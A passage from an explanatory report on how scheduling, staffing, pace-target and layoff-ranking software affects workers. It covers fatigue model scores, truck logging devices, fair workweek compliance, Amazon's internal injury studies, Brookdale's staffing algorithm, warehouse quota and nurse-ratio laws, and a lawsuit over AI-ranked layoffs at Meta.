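The worker in the last row has been awake for only eight hours but is less alert than someone ten hours into an ordinary day. Even her score overstates her alertness, because it treats her daytime sleep as equal in quality to sleep at night.

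Commercial products convert such estimates to their own scales. On the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool (FAST), a score above 90 means well rested and one below 70 means very fatigued, as Raslear (2012) explained in a presentation for the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). On Fatigue Audit InterDyne (FAID), a higher score means more fatigue. It scores the past seven days of work and gives more weight to hours that displace valuable sleep. A typical office week scores about 41, according to *High risk, low rest*, a study of emergency medicine that uses 80 as the threshold for risk.

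### Scores in airline and railway schedules

Airlines mainly use the scores to compare schedules. A planner can score two versions of a pairing, the sequence of flights a crew works before returning to base, and choose the less tiring one. Since the models can connect to rostering systems, an airline can also add the score to the optimization, as a penalty or as a limit that discards any pairing beyond a threshold. A white paper by the human factors task force of IATA, the airline industry association, endorses using scores to improve pairings. But IATA's *Uses and Limitations of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025) also warns that a pairing may score differently on its own than as part of a full roster. A roster can therefore be unsafe even if every pairing in it is within the limit.

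Part 228 of the federal railroad rules requires US passenger railroads to score one full cycle of each schedule with an approved model, except for daytime schedules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Analysis of work schedules; submissions; FRA review and approval of submissions*). *Hours of Service Changing for Passenger Rail Workers* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reported that the proposed rule required analysis of any schedule that included work before 4 a.m. or after 8 p.m.

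A schedule exceeds the threshold if its FAST score is 70 or lower, or its FAID score is 72 or higher, for at least 20% of the time worked in a tour of duty. In an eight-hour tour, that is 96 minutes, so a schedule that left a train's engineer very fatigued for the last hour and a half would pass.

A schedule that exceeds the threshold is not banned, but the railroad must report it to the FRA. The railroad must then reduce the fatigue with measures from an approved plan, argue that the schedule is operationally necessary and that no such measures would reduce the fatigue enough, or do both. The FRA reviews the submission and audits schedules every two years. The railroad must also consult the affected employees and their unions in good faith. If they disagree with the railroad, they can send the FRA a statement, which it must consider.

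This limit is less strict than those in the assignment formula, but the railroad has to justify each exception to an outsider. The procedure is weaker for later changes, because a railroad can start using a new schedule before the FRA approves it and has to stop only if the FRA disapproves.

### How far to trust the score

The best evidence for the fatigue models comes from railway accidents. If a score measures fatigue, it should predict accidents caused by human error but not those with other causes, such as a broken rail. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* applied this test to FAID, using the work histories of people involved in 732 human-error accidents and 1,944 others, and FAID passed. But the researchers could not work out directly from the accidents how much risk each score represented, so they matched FAID's scale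 to that of a model others had already calibrated. *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2017) identifies that model as FAST. If FAST's cut-off of 70 is in the wrong place, FAID's probably is too.

Sherry and Philbrick also report that none of the models they discuss was very good at predicting the effects of restricted sleep, meaning several short nights in a row. Rail workers usually face this pattern. A model that predicts well in a laboratory where people stay awake all night can still be inaccurate for a week of early starts.

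The Brazilian study compared crew members' ratings of their own fatigue and sleepiness with scores from SAFTE-FAST, software from the same family as FAST. The correlations were only −0.24 for fatigue and −0.18 for sleepiness, so the scores accounted for about 6% and 3% of the differences between people. The software tracked the rise in fatigue after midnight but underestimated fatigue in the evening. It estimated that 47 of 263 crew members were asleep while they were filling in the questionnaire. Self-ratings are imprecise too, and a model of the average person can be useful for comparing rosters even when it is poor at predicting how one pilot feels. But an airline should not use such a score to tell a pilot that she is fit to fly.

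Regulators have warned against exactly that. ITSR, then the rail safety regulator in New South Wales, found that many operators treated a FAID score below 80 as a sign of safety. In ITSR's *Use of bio-mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010), two patterns of consecutive night shifts show the problem:

| Night shift | Estimated sleep | Peak FAID score |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | 4.3 hours | 100 |
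| 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | 4.6 hours | 79 |

Workers on the later shift sleep about 18 minutes more, and their schedule falls just below 80. The score also stops rising after seven days, even if the worker keeps losing sleep. Operators had taken 80 from research comparing drunkenness with staying awake for 21 or 22 hours straight, which affects people differently from several nights of too little sleep.

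An optimizer makes this weakness worse. If longer night shifts save money, the cheapest acceptable schedules will often score 78 or 79, where an error in the model does the most damage. ITSR recommended reporting scores in narrow bands, since wide bands can hide schedules bunched just below a limit. A firm can also set its own limit well inside the threshold and add simple rules that don't depend on the model, such as a maximum number of consecutive nights. ITSR and IATA say that a model should not be the only basis for approving a schedule.

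### When harm moves somewhere else

Even a well-placed limit can fail if it shifts the harm to something the limit does not cover. US truck drivers may drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and must then take at least ten hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Drivers used to record their hours on paper, and many falsified the records. In December 2017 the government began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all large trucks, and in April 2018 it began strictly enforcing the requirement.

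*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used crash records and four million roadside inspections to compare small trucking firms with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. The devices improved compliance. Supply Chain Dive reported that, across the industry, the share of inspections that found a violation of the hours rules fell from 6% before the mandate to 2.5% under strict enforcement. Among firms with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

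Pay is the most likely reason. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile or by the load. Suppose a driver used to drive 12 hours a day at an average of 55 miles an hour, covering 660 miles. With an enforced limit of 11 hours, she covers 605 miles and, at 60 cents a mile, loses 33 dollars a day. To earn the same as before, she has to average 60 miles an hour. Waiting to load or unload adds to the pressure, because it uses up the 14-hour day and firms rarely pay for it. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) points out that drivers can still hide some of that time by logging a wait at a warehouse as rest, because the devices record driving only when the truck is moving.

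The effect on crashes is less certain. The government had forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. A University of Arkansas news release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, reports that accidents rose 11.6% for independent drivers and 9% for firms with two to 20 trucks. The published article concludes more cautiously that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms and may have risen. According to Land Line, total weekly crashes were 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement, but the light enforcement period fell mostly in winter. Elking (2022) also found no reduction in road deaths.

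An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the finding on speeding. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. He credits systems, often installed with the logging devices, that show firms how fast their trucks are going. But the mandate was already in force for more than three months of his earlier period, and the industry total can fall even if violations at small firms rise. If he is right about the cause, his explanation still supports the general point, because drivers slowed down where their employers could see their speed.

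*Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers* (Holzhacker, Loch and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed drivers subject to the mandate with others who were exempt. Serious violations fell, but affected drivers worked less and were more likely to leave the industry or become subcontractors. The limit had a positive shadow price, and drivers bore much of the burden.

Scheduling software can move harm in the same way, and it searches the remaining options far more thoroughly than a driver can. If it is not allowed to cancel a published shift, the cheapest response may be to publish fewer shifts and add others at short notice. For each limit, the firm should list what the software could change instead and track those things from the start. The firm can also remove the incentive that causes harm to move. Paying truckers by the hour should weaken the incentive to speed, though the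 National Academies found no randomized trial of the idea.

### Why limits in law fail in the software

A legal limit protects workers only if the software applies it correctly and managers cannot get around it. Lynn and colleagues examined whether both conditions hold for fair workweek laws. Between November 2022 and August 2023 they interviewed 38 people: 13 workers, eight regulators, seven managers, six lawyers who defend employers, and four worker advocates. They also reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products. Thirty-two sites advertised features for complying with labour law and 23 cited specific fair workweek provisions, but none explained how the features worked.

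Some of the rules are hard to turn into code. One lawyer asked whether an employer owes predictability pay when a worker asks to leave early and still gets paid for the full shift, since the software would record the change as the employer's. The duty to offer hours to current staff before hiring is also hard to code, because hiring and scheduling are usually in separate parts of the software. Regulators could have settled more of these questions, but some deliberately kept their guidance vague because they feared employers would use it to find loopholes.

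A limit also needs a numerical threshold. Most of the laws require employers to give new workers an estimate of their hours, but in the study's comparison only New York and Seattle specify how far actual hours must differ from the estimate to count as a significant change. One regulator said she never knew what to do with the estimates she received.

Vendors have little reason to get the details of local scheduling laws right, because the laws cover only a few places and industries, and losing those customers would hardly affect a large vendor's income. One regulator doubted that any company would build a custom version if a city the size of Hoboken, New Jersey, passed its own rules. Another described vendors taking advice on local scheduling law from a payroll accountant in a different state.

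The design of a screen can undo a rule that the code applies correctly. One product asked workers who stayed late whether they would waive their extra pay, and showed the option to take the pay only after they had declined to waive it. The regulator who found this told the vendor, "Well, that's cheating." In other systems, managers choose the reason for each schedule change from a list, and regulators saw them choose whichever reason avoided the payment. Managers who did pay sometimes used the money "as a carrot" to get people to stay late. This is legal, and it is how a price works, but one regulator considered it the opposite of the law's purpose.

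Many products only warn about violations. One manager's software marked any rest of less than eight hours with a small triangle, which she sometimes overlooked. "I wish it would actually prevent you from doing it," she said. Because the software still allowed shorter rests, it had no rest limit in the sense used in the assignment formula. The eight-hour threshold was also shorter than the minimum in any of the seven laws that set one.

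Blocking the schedule is safer, provided the rule in the code is correct. If it is wrong, the software repeats the error in every store, and no one may notice. One family that ran a franchise asked head office to recommend software that would keep them within the law. They used it and had more violations than ever before.

The records often lack the detail to show what happened. Seattle's law waives the extra pay for some changes only if the manager has talked to the worker individually. Employers offered a ticked box as proof, but workers told the regulator that no such conversation had taken place. Workers must also consent before the extra work starts, which is hard to arrange when customers are waiting, and many records don't include a time. A firm that wants to know whether its limits are being followed should have workers confirm changes from their own phones, with the time recorded,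 and should log every attempt to override a limit.

The study cannot show how common these failures are, and the researchers did not interview any vendors. Some participants also saw benefits. Detailed records can reveal managers who edit workers' clock-in times, and they make it harder for employers to argue that compliance is impossible.

### What breaking a limit costs

Starbucks agreed in December 2025 to pay $38.9 million over its scheduling in New York City. According to the city's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), more than 300 Starbucks shops had cut workers' hours arbitrarily, kept people in part-time work against their will and failed to give them predictable schedules. The city counted over 500,000 violations between July 2021 and July 2024. Restaurant Dive (2025) described these as allegations, which the settlement resolved. About $35.5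 million goes to more than 15,000 workers, at $50 to $3,900 each, according to Cardman (2025), in *Starbucks Agrees to Largest Worker-Protection Settlement in NYC History*, and the rest is civil penalties. Starbucks also agreed to comply with the law from then on.

The settlement was the largest for worker protection in the city's history, but it comes to less than 78 dollars per violation. Under the same law, an employer that cuts a fast-food worker's hours with less than a day's notice owes her 75 dollars, or less if it gives more notice. The comparison is rough because the violations were of several kinds, but it suggests that Starbucks paid about what it would have owed for late changes anyway, in some cases more than four years later.

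An employer can expect to pay even less if some violations go undetected. If the city catches one violation in three, a 78-dollar penalty averages 26 dollars per violation, and the city would have to charge at least 225 dollars to make breaking the law as expensive as a 75-dollar payment. At current penalty levels, a firm that relies on the city to enforce its limits is still treating them as fairly low prices.

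## Setting staffing levels and the pace of work

Rest limits protect workers between shifts. During a shift, how hard the work is on them depends largely on how many people are working and how fast the firm expects them to go. Software usually calculates both from how long each task takes and how many tasks the firm expects.

### From task times to a target

Let $v_i$ be the expected number of tasks of type $i$ in a shift, $t_i$ the minutes each one takes, and $m$ the minutes one worker can spend on tasks. The firm then needs

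$$N = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, t_i}{m} \text{ workers.}$$

Suppose each of a care home's 40 residents needs 36 minutes of help during an eight-hour day shift, or 1,440 minutes in total. If the software counts all 480 minutes of each worker's shift as time for tasks, it calculates that three workers are needed. If it sets aside an hour per worker for breaks, handovers and walking between rooms, the result is 3.4.

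Both answers depend on the work being spread evenly over the day. If 24 of each resident's 36 minutes fall between 7 and 9 a.m., when people need help to wash, dress and eat, the home has 960 minutes of work to do in two hours and needs eight workers. Three workers would take more than five hours, so some residents would still be waiting at noon.

Random requests cause delays too. In the simplest queueing model, one worker answers calls that take $t$ minutes each on average, and she is busy for a share $u$ of her time. The average wait is

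$$t \times \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Suppose a call handler's calls take six minutes each. If she goes from being busy 80% of the time to 90%, her idle time halves and residents' average wait more than doubles, from 24 minutes to 54.

A pace target uses similar arithmetic. If one item takes $t$ seconds and the firm adds an allowance $a$ for rest and interruptions, the hourly target is

$$\frac{3600}{t\,(1+a)}.$$

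At ten seconds an item, a 20% allowance gives a target of 300 an hour, and no allowance gives 360.

Such averages can hide how fast some people have to work, as in Amazon's warehouses. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), describes a packer near St. Louis who had 37 seconds to fill a box, whether it held one item or 30. Another worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including trips to the toilet and any time his machine was jammed. If he stopped for five minutes in an hour, he had to average just under 12 seconds an item for the rest of it.

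Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for factors such as the season. It says this is meant to let the vast majority of workers meet them. But a pace that most people can keep up for a week may still injure them over several years. If workers speed up because they fear falling behind, a target based on their recent pace will also rise.

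A standard applied to everyone can be wrong for an individual even if it suits the team. Labor Notes' *‘Delay, Deny, Discipline’ Is Amazon’s Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the treatment of Willamina Barclay, a pregnant picker in Rochester, New York, who felt lightheaded and asked for a seat. According to the suit, her manager refused because he would then have to give everyone a chair.

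### What Project Soteria found

Amazon had studied whether its pace of work injured people. The Senate committee learned of two such studies from an Amazon employee's testimony in a Washington State case, and then obtained some of the documents. The committee's account is incomplete and comes from one side of a dispute, but much of it is based on Amazon's own documents.

Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible explanations. Injuries were most strongly associated with order volume, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

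The team also examined two policies Amazon had changed that spring, when it paused automatic warnings for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. At some sites, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first warning for slow work. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury.

These findings have weaknesses. A worker whose shoulder is starting to hurt may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury, so the warning may not have caused it. A worker who can stay at home when she is sore may recover without reporting an injury. The pandemic also changed many other things in the warehouses at the same time.

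The team asked Amazon to keep the pause on warnings while it studied them further, and apparently also to test more flexible time off at a few sites. Leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 paper, the leaders wanted narrower proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery.

### From fewer injuries to faster picking

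That answer changed the problem the team was solving. Let $I(r,z)$ be the injury rate when workers handle $r$ items an hour under policies $z$, such as time off and staffing. The team had started by looking for policies that would lower $I$. The August paper instead looked for a way to

$$\text{maximize } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(r,z) \le \bar{I},$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the highest injury rate the firm will accept.

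The injury rate is now subject to a limit, $\bar{I}$. If that limit is set at the current injury rate, any policy that makes the work safer allows the firm to raise the pace until injuries return to where they were, so a limit does not necessarily protect workers better than a price on injuries would.

The team calculated that pickers, who take items from shelves that robots bring to them, could go from 282 items an hour to 341 with no rise in injuries. This would have required Amazon to increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and fill every position. Amazon would also have had to issue many more warnings, even though the team found that warned workers were injured more often. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

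Amazon did accept one of the team's proposals for a while. When it resumed automatic warnings in October 2020, it applied them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. It later went back to 5%.

In 2021 the team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains, fell by half among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job. Their average pace first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The test covered only one warehouse for about three months, but it suggests that safety and output do not always conflict. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, though the committee could not establish whether that came from this pilot.

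### The second team's audit

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots to give pickers a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves arrived. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, made up of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to check the analysis.

Core AI reported flaws in Soteria's methods and found no statistically significant causal link between pace and injury. In its analysis, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", meaning a higher intrinsic likelihood of injury.

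A picker who hurts her back and slows down would produce the same pattern. Core AI acknowledged this problem. It could compare a worker's pace and injuries only on the same day and could not follow anyone over time. It also lacked data on the pace managers had asked for, so it could not test whether high targets made people rush. Its criticism of Soteria may still be right, but its own comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if the same person worked faster.

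A trial that slowed the robots at some randomly chosen sites could have settled much of the argument. Core AI recommended stopping the proposed pilot, and Amazon stopped it. The company instead tested holding safety and wellbeing meetings for new workers every two weeks rather than monthly, and concluded that the change reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

Another Amazon study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker should repeat the picking movement at most 1,940 times in a ten-hour shift to protect her lower back. With an hour of breaks, that is about 216 picks an hour. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

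Suppose a worker picks 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. She reaches the limit after

$$\frac{1940}{300} \approx 6.5 \text{ hours.}$$

If she keeps picking for the remaining two and a half hours, she makes another 760 picks. To pick all day and stay within the limit, she would have to slow to one item every 16.7 seconds, and the warehouse would need 39% more hours of picking to ship the same goods.

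Moving her to another job after six and a half hours would be much cheaper, because a colleague from that job could pick in her place at full speed. The move helps only if the other job strains her back less. The rotation pilot came close to this design, since a picker who spends a quarter of her nine working hours elsewhere picks for 6.75 hours and makes 2,025 picks at this pace.

It is less clear how much the limit would reduce injuries. Elderwand estimated a 19.1% fall in the risk of musculoskeletal disorders. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that risk is proportional to picks. But Elderwand also reported that each additional 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only 3% to 4%. The two figures may be for different kinds of injury, but a firm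 should not count on the larger reduction.

Elderwand proposed adapting software that already suggested 30-second breaks so that it would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast. It recommended a preliminary trial to check whether this disrupted operations, and acknowledged that the sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work, so the limit itself remained untested.

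Testing the limit properly would require a large trial. If 5 in 100 pickers are injured each year and the limit reduces that to 4, a trial would need roughly 6,700 pickers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers could run a trial that large, but Amazon has more than 800,000 frontline workers in the United States.

The documents and testimony give different reasons for each decision:

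| Proposal | What Amazon did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause on speed warnings | Refused | Wanted proposals that would not reduce productivity or delay orders |
| Test more flexible time off | Refused | The same |
| Warn the slowest 3% instead of 5% | Adopted, then reversed | None found |
| Rotate pickers between jobs | Ran a pilot; later use unclear | None found |
| Slow the robots | Stopped the planned pilot | Core AI disputed the link between pace and injury |
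| Limit picks to 1,940 a shift | Did not enforce the limit | Software could not enforce it |

### Amazon's reply, the rulings and the settlement

Amazon calls the Senate report "wrong on the facts". It says it never used Soteria, which its economists had found flawed, and that forced breaks proved ineffective in the Elderwand pilot. It also points out that the committee's staff interviewed only 135 workers.

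Amazon's main argument is that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% and its rate of injuries that kept workers off the job fell by 75% from 2019 to 2023, while deliveries got faster. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, and says it did not push people harder. If so, the trend can't show whether faster picking injures people, because deliveries can speed up without workers picking faster.

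The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had nearly twice the injury rate of other warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 workers, because its own have 1,400 on average. A company's injury rate can fall by 28% and still be well above its competitors'.

Amazon's strongest outside support comes from a ruling in Washington State. In *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022), the state's Department of Labor & Industries reported that 10 of the 12 processes it examined at the Kent warehouse created a serious hazard, and blamed the pace of work. After months of testimony, a judge dismissed that citation and three others in July 2024. The judge found the state's case linking high injury rates to specific jobs "unpersuasive", according to the Bend Bulletin's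 *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). An appeals board upheld the decision in October, and the state said it would go to court. The ruling counts against the claim that Amazon's pace was proven dangerous, but it doesn't establish that there was no hazard.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, settled its strain-injury cases against Amazon. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), it withdrew its citations at nine sites and kept one, at a warehouse in Illinois. Amazon paid $145,000 and admitted nothing. It agreed to assess risks at each site, train workers and let inspectors check its compliance for two years. None of these obligations caps the pace of work, and the agreement expires in December 2026 unless the parties have extended it.

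The settlement also lists changes Amazon had already made, including an algorithm that directs people to pick and stow goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height. Amazon says this reduced cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%, and on the shoulder by 7%. The reduction is small but useful because it did not require a slower pace.

### When the firm knows about the harm

The harms at LanguageLine were left out of scheduling decisions partly because nobody recorded them. At Amazon, researchers had measured injuries, identified likely causes and proposed remedies, but the people who set the objective declined to act on most of what they were told. Better measurement would not have solved the problem there.

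Amazon's economists had reasonable criticisms of Soteria, and a firm is entitled to reject a weak study. But Amazon's leaders made the first refusals in 2020, about two years before the audit, and the reason recorded in the documents was productivity. Elderwand's preliminary trial was similarly biased, because it was designed to judge the limit by how much the limit disrupted operations.

A firm's leaders can make this failure less likely by agreeing, before a study starts, on the injury reduction that would justify a slower pace and the cost they would accept for it. Someone who isn't judged on output should make the final decision. The firm could also give workers or an outside body a say, since its leaders can always overrule an internal safety team.

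### Brookdale's staffing software

In a care home, a target that is too tight harms residents as well as staff. Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator of homes for older people in the United States, set staffing with a program called Service Alignment. Its inventors had timed caregivers with stopwatches on tasks such as making beds and changing soiled briefs, according to the Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024).

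The program forced many homes to cut staff, as Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024) reports. Managers repeatedly complained that it underestimated the work. McKnight's Senior Living reports that residents went without showers, rooms went uncleaned and vulnerable people were left unsupervised. At a home in Chicago, tiny elevators kept staff from moving residents in large groups, according to a copy of the Post's article published by OAIMA. Task times measured in another building would not include the extra work this caused.

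The company's goals may have mattered as much as how it timed tasks. When Brookdale introduced the program, its chief executive said that one main aim was to "make sure that we don't over-staff", according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2024) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for better long-term care. A firm that corrects only the estimates that are too high will end up understaffed, even if the original errors were random.

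The AI Incident Database's *Incident 716* links understaffing to the death of Louise Walker, a resident of Brookdale's Jacksonville home, after a fall in 2021. A single death can't show what the program caused, since residents also fall in well-staffed homes. Comparing falls across many homes before and after the program cut staff would be much better evidence.

Brookdale told McKnight's that it disagreed with the Post's description of the program. AARP's *California Sues Brookdale Nursing Homes* describes two lawsuits, in Florida and North Carolina, that accuse the company of providing less staff and care than its marketing promised. By July 2025, the parties to one suit over Brookdale's practices had reached a settlement that still needed approval, according to a news report republished by NASGA (2025), a campaign group.

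### Warehouse quota laws

Several states now regulate the pace of warehouse work. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas in writing, and bans quotas that keep people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. In June 2024 the state fined Amazon nearly $6 million under the law. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas. The Senate HELP Committee considers this a semantic distinction, because workers reported specific hourly targets and discipline for missing them. Even without setting a number, a firm can create the same pressure by ranking workers against each other, so a disclosure law needs to cover rankings too.

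Washington State's law took effect in July 2024. The state issued its first fines under the law, totalling more than $26,000, to a Safeway distribution centre in Auburn, according to its *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025). Inspectors found that the quotas changed often and left no time to use the toilet outside scheduled breaks. They also found that the pace was a serious hazard for workers who loaded produce onto pallets by hand. Safeway appealed.

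Allowances for toilet breaks and walking can lower a target. At 12 seconds an item, a worker can handle 300 items in an hour, but only 250 if the firm sets aside ten minutes for these. The firm could still keep the target at 300 by assuming ten seconds an item instead, so inspectors need to check the task times as well as the allowances.

New York passed a quota law in 2022 and an injury reduction law in 2024. Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island say little has changed, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which funds the union's work. In October 2026 a coalition asked the state to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026), and in early November the state opened an investigation at JFK8. Fines and complaints show that enforcement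 has begun, but not whether the laws have reduced injuries.

### Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios

California has limited hospital workloads more directly since 2004 by setting a maximum number of patients per nurse. The maximum is five on general medical and surgical wards, so a ward with 24 patients needs five nurses. It applies at all times, including meal breaks, so a hospital can't meet it by averaging a quiet night with a busy morning. Hospitals must also add nurses when patients are sicker than usual, which partly accounts for differences between people.

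In *California's nurse-to-patient ratio law and occupational injury*, Leigh and colleagues (2015) compared changes in nurses' injuries and illnesses in California with those in other states, and estimated that the law reduced them by about 32% among registered nurses. Other changes in California at the same time could account for part of that reduction.

Nurse staffing mandates have had mixed results for patients. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook et al., 2012) found that California's law improved staffing at hospitals that had been short of nurses but did not reduce the complications studied among their patients. In Queensland, Australia, McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals required to meet a nurse-to-patient ratio with 28 that were not. Deaths fell significantly only at the hospitals with the ratio, where shorter stays and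 fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

A nurse-to-patient ratio limits how many patients a nurse has but not how much work each patient requires. A hospital could meet the ratio and still dismiss the assistants who help nurses lift patients, so it should also track nurses' injuries and the number of support staff.

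## Choosing whom to dismiss

A hospital that meets its nurse ratio by dismissing assistants still has to decide which ones to dismiss. By that stage a firm has usually settled how many jobs to cut, but not who will bear a loss that may last for years. Software can rank everyone in seconds from records the firm already holds, but who is dismissed also depends on several choices people make before and after the software runs.

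### From a pool of staff to a list of names

Suppose a firm has 100 customer-support workers in five teams of 20 and plans to dismiss ten. It first has to define the pool of people it will compare. If all 100 do interchangeable work, the natural pool is all of them. If the firm instead compares only one team's members, half of that team will lose their jobs, however well they have worked. A manager who wants to get rid of particular people can draw the pool around them, so the firm should define the pool before anyone sees the scores.

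A firm in a hurry will base its dismissal criteria on whatever it already logs, such as tickets closed or hours active. A worker who spends her afternoons training new colleagues closes fewer tickets, and she gets no credit in the logs for the tickets they close. Firms also originally collected some measures for other purposes. A dashboard that counts how often people use AI tools may help a firm decide whom to train, but it is little help in judging who can do the jobs that will remain.

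Scoring adds its own errors. If one manager's ratings average 3.1 out of 5 and another's average 3.9, a firm that ranks workers by raw ratings will mostly dismiss those who had the stricter manager. Scores near the cut-off also tend to be close together, so a firm dismissing ten people may choose between the tenth and eleventh from the bottom on a fraction of a point.

The firm should then check the draft list for patterns. Suppose 20 of the 100 workers took leave during the year, and six of them are among the ten workers on it.

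| | Workers | On the list | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Took no leave | 80 | 4 | 5% |

If leave made no difference, the firm would expect about two leave-takers on the list, and six or more would appear by chance about once in 250 times. A count that high is a good reason to look for the cause before dismissing anyone, though it doesn't prove the scoring is at fault.

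A layoff can pass a test based on retention rates even when one group is dismissed much more often than others. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In a layoff, being selected could mean keeping one's job. A firm that dismisses 20% of leave-takers and 9% of everyone else keeps 80% and 91%. The ratio of those retention rates is 0.88, which passes, although leave-takers lost their jobs at more than twice the rate of their colleagues. A firm that wants to find this problem should compare dismissal rates as well.

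Last, someone has to decide whom to dismiss. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, advice to employers from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns that a manager who merely approves a ranking built on flawed inputs adds little. She needs to know how the software produced the ranking and have real authority to change it, though courts are still working out how much human review is enough. If the firm plans ten dismissals, removing one name puts the eleventh worker on the list unless the firm accepts nine. The firm can avoid some of these choices by asking for volunteers first, which can also reduce the harm because a worker with another job in view loses much less than one without.

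### Four months of leave

The easiest error to make, and the easiest to fix, is comparing employees' output without adjusting for time away. Suppose one employee produces 80 units in eight months and spends the other four on medical leave, while a colleague produces 108 units working all twelve months.

| | Units in the year | Months worked | Units per month worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who took leave | 80 | 8 | 10 |
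| Colleague | 108 | 12 | 9 |

The employee who took leave ranks last by yearly total but first by output per month worked. To match her colleague's yearly total in the eight months she worked, she would have had to produce 13.5 units a month, 50% more than her colleague's monthly output.

Dividing by months worked is much better than using totals, but it can still mislead if the work is seasonal. Suppose the leave fell in a slow period, when the colleague produced only five units a month. The colleague made 88 units in the eight months when both were at work, or 11 a month, and was the more productive. If the leave instead fell in the busy season, when the colleague produced 12 a month, the colleague made only 7.5 a month in the rest of the year. The firm should therefore compare their output over the months when both were at work.

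Eight months of data also give a less reliable average than twelve. If each person's monthly output typically varies by about three units, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 1.4 \text{ units.}$$

The actual difference is one unit, so the firm can't reliably tell which of the two workers is more productive. It would do better to treat them as tied and use another criterion to decide whom to dismiss.

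For someone who was on leave for the whole period, the calculation is zero divided by zero. Software that records the undefined score as zero ranks her last. The firm has to choose a rule for this case, such as using her results from the last full period before the leave.

### What the Meta employees allege

The 26 Meta employees say their company made the first of these mistakes on a large scale. Their suit, filed on July 13, 2026, appears to be the first against a major US company over the use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026).

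The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked people with a "constellation" of internal systems. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists Metamate, a language-model assistant, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents. The plaintiffs also describe productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content, browser history and email, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools. They say Meta did not adjust any of these inputs for time employees spent on leave.

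Some of the allegations concern managers more than software. One plaintiff's manager linked his lower rating to the "broken time" when an injury kept him from working, according to the complaint as described by Tilo (2026) in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. Another plaintiff says a manager told him he would "definitely" lose his job if he applied for leave, then refused to put this in writing. A third says her AI adoption score fell because the system counted her leave as a gap instead of removing it from the period.

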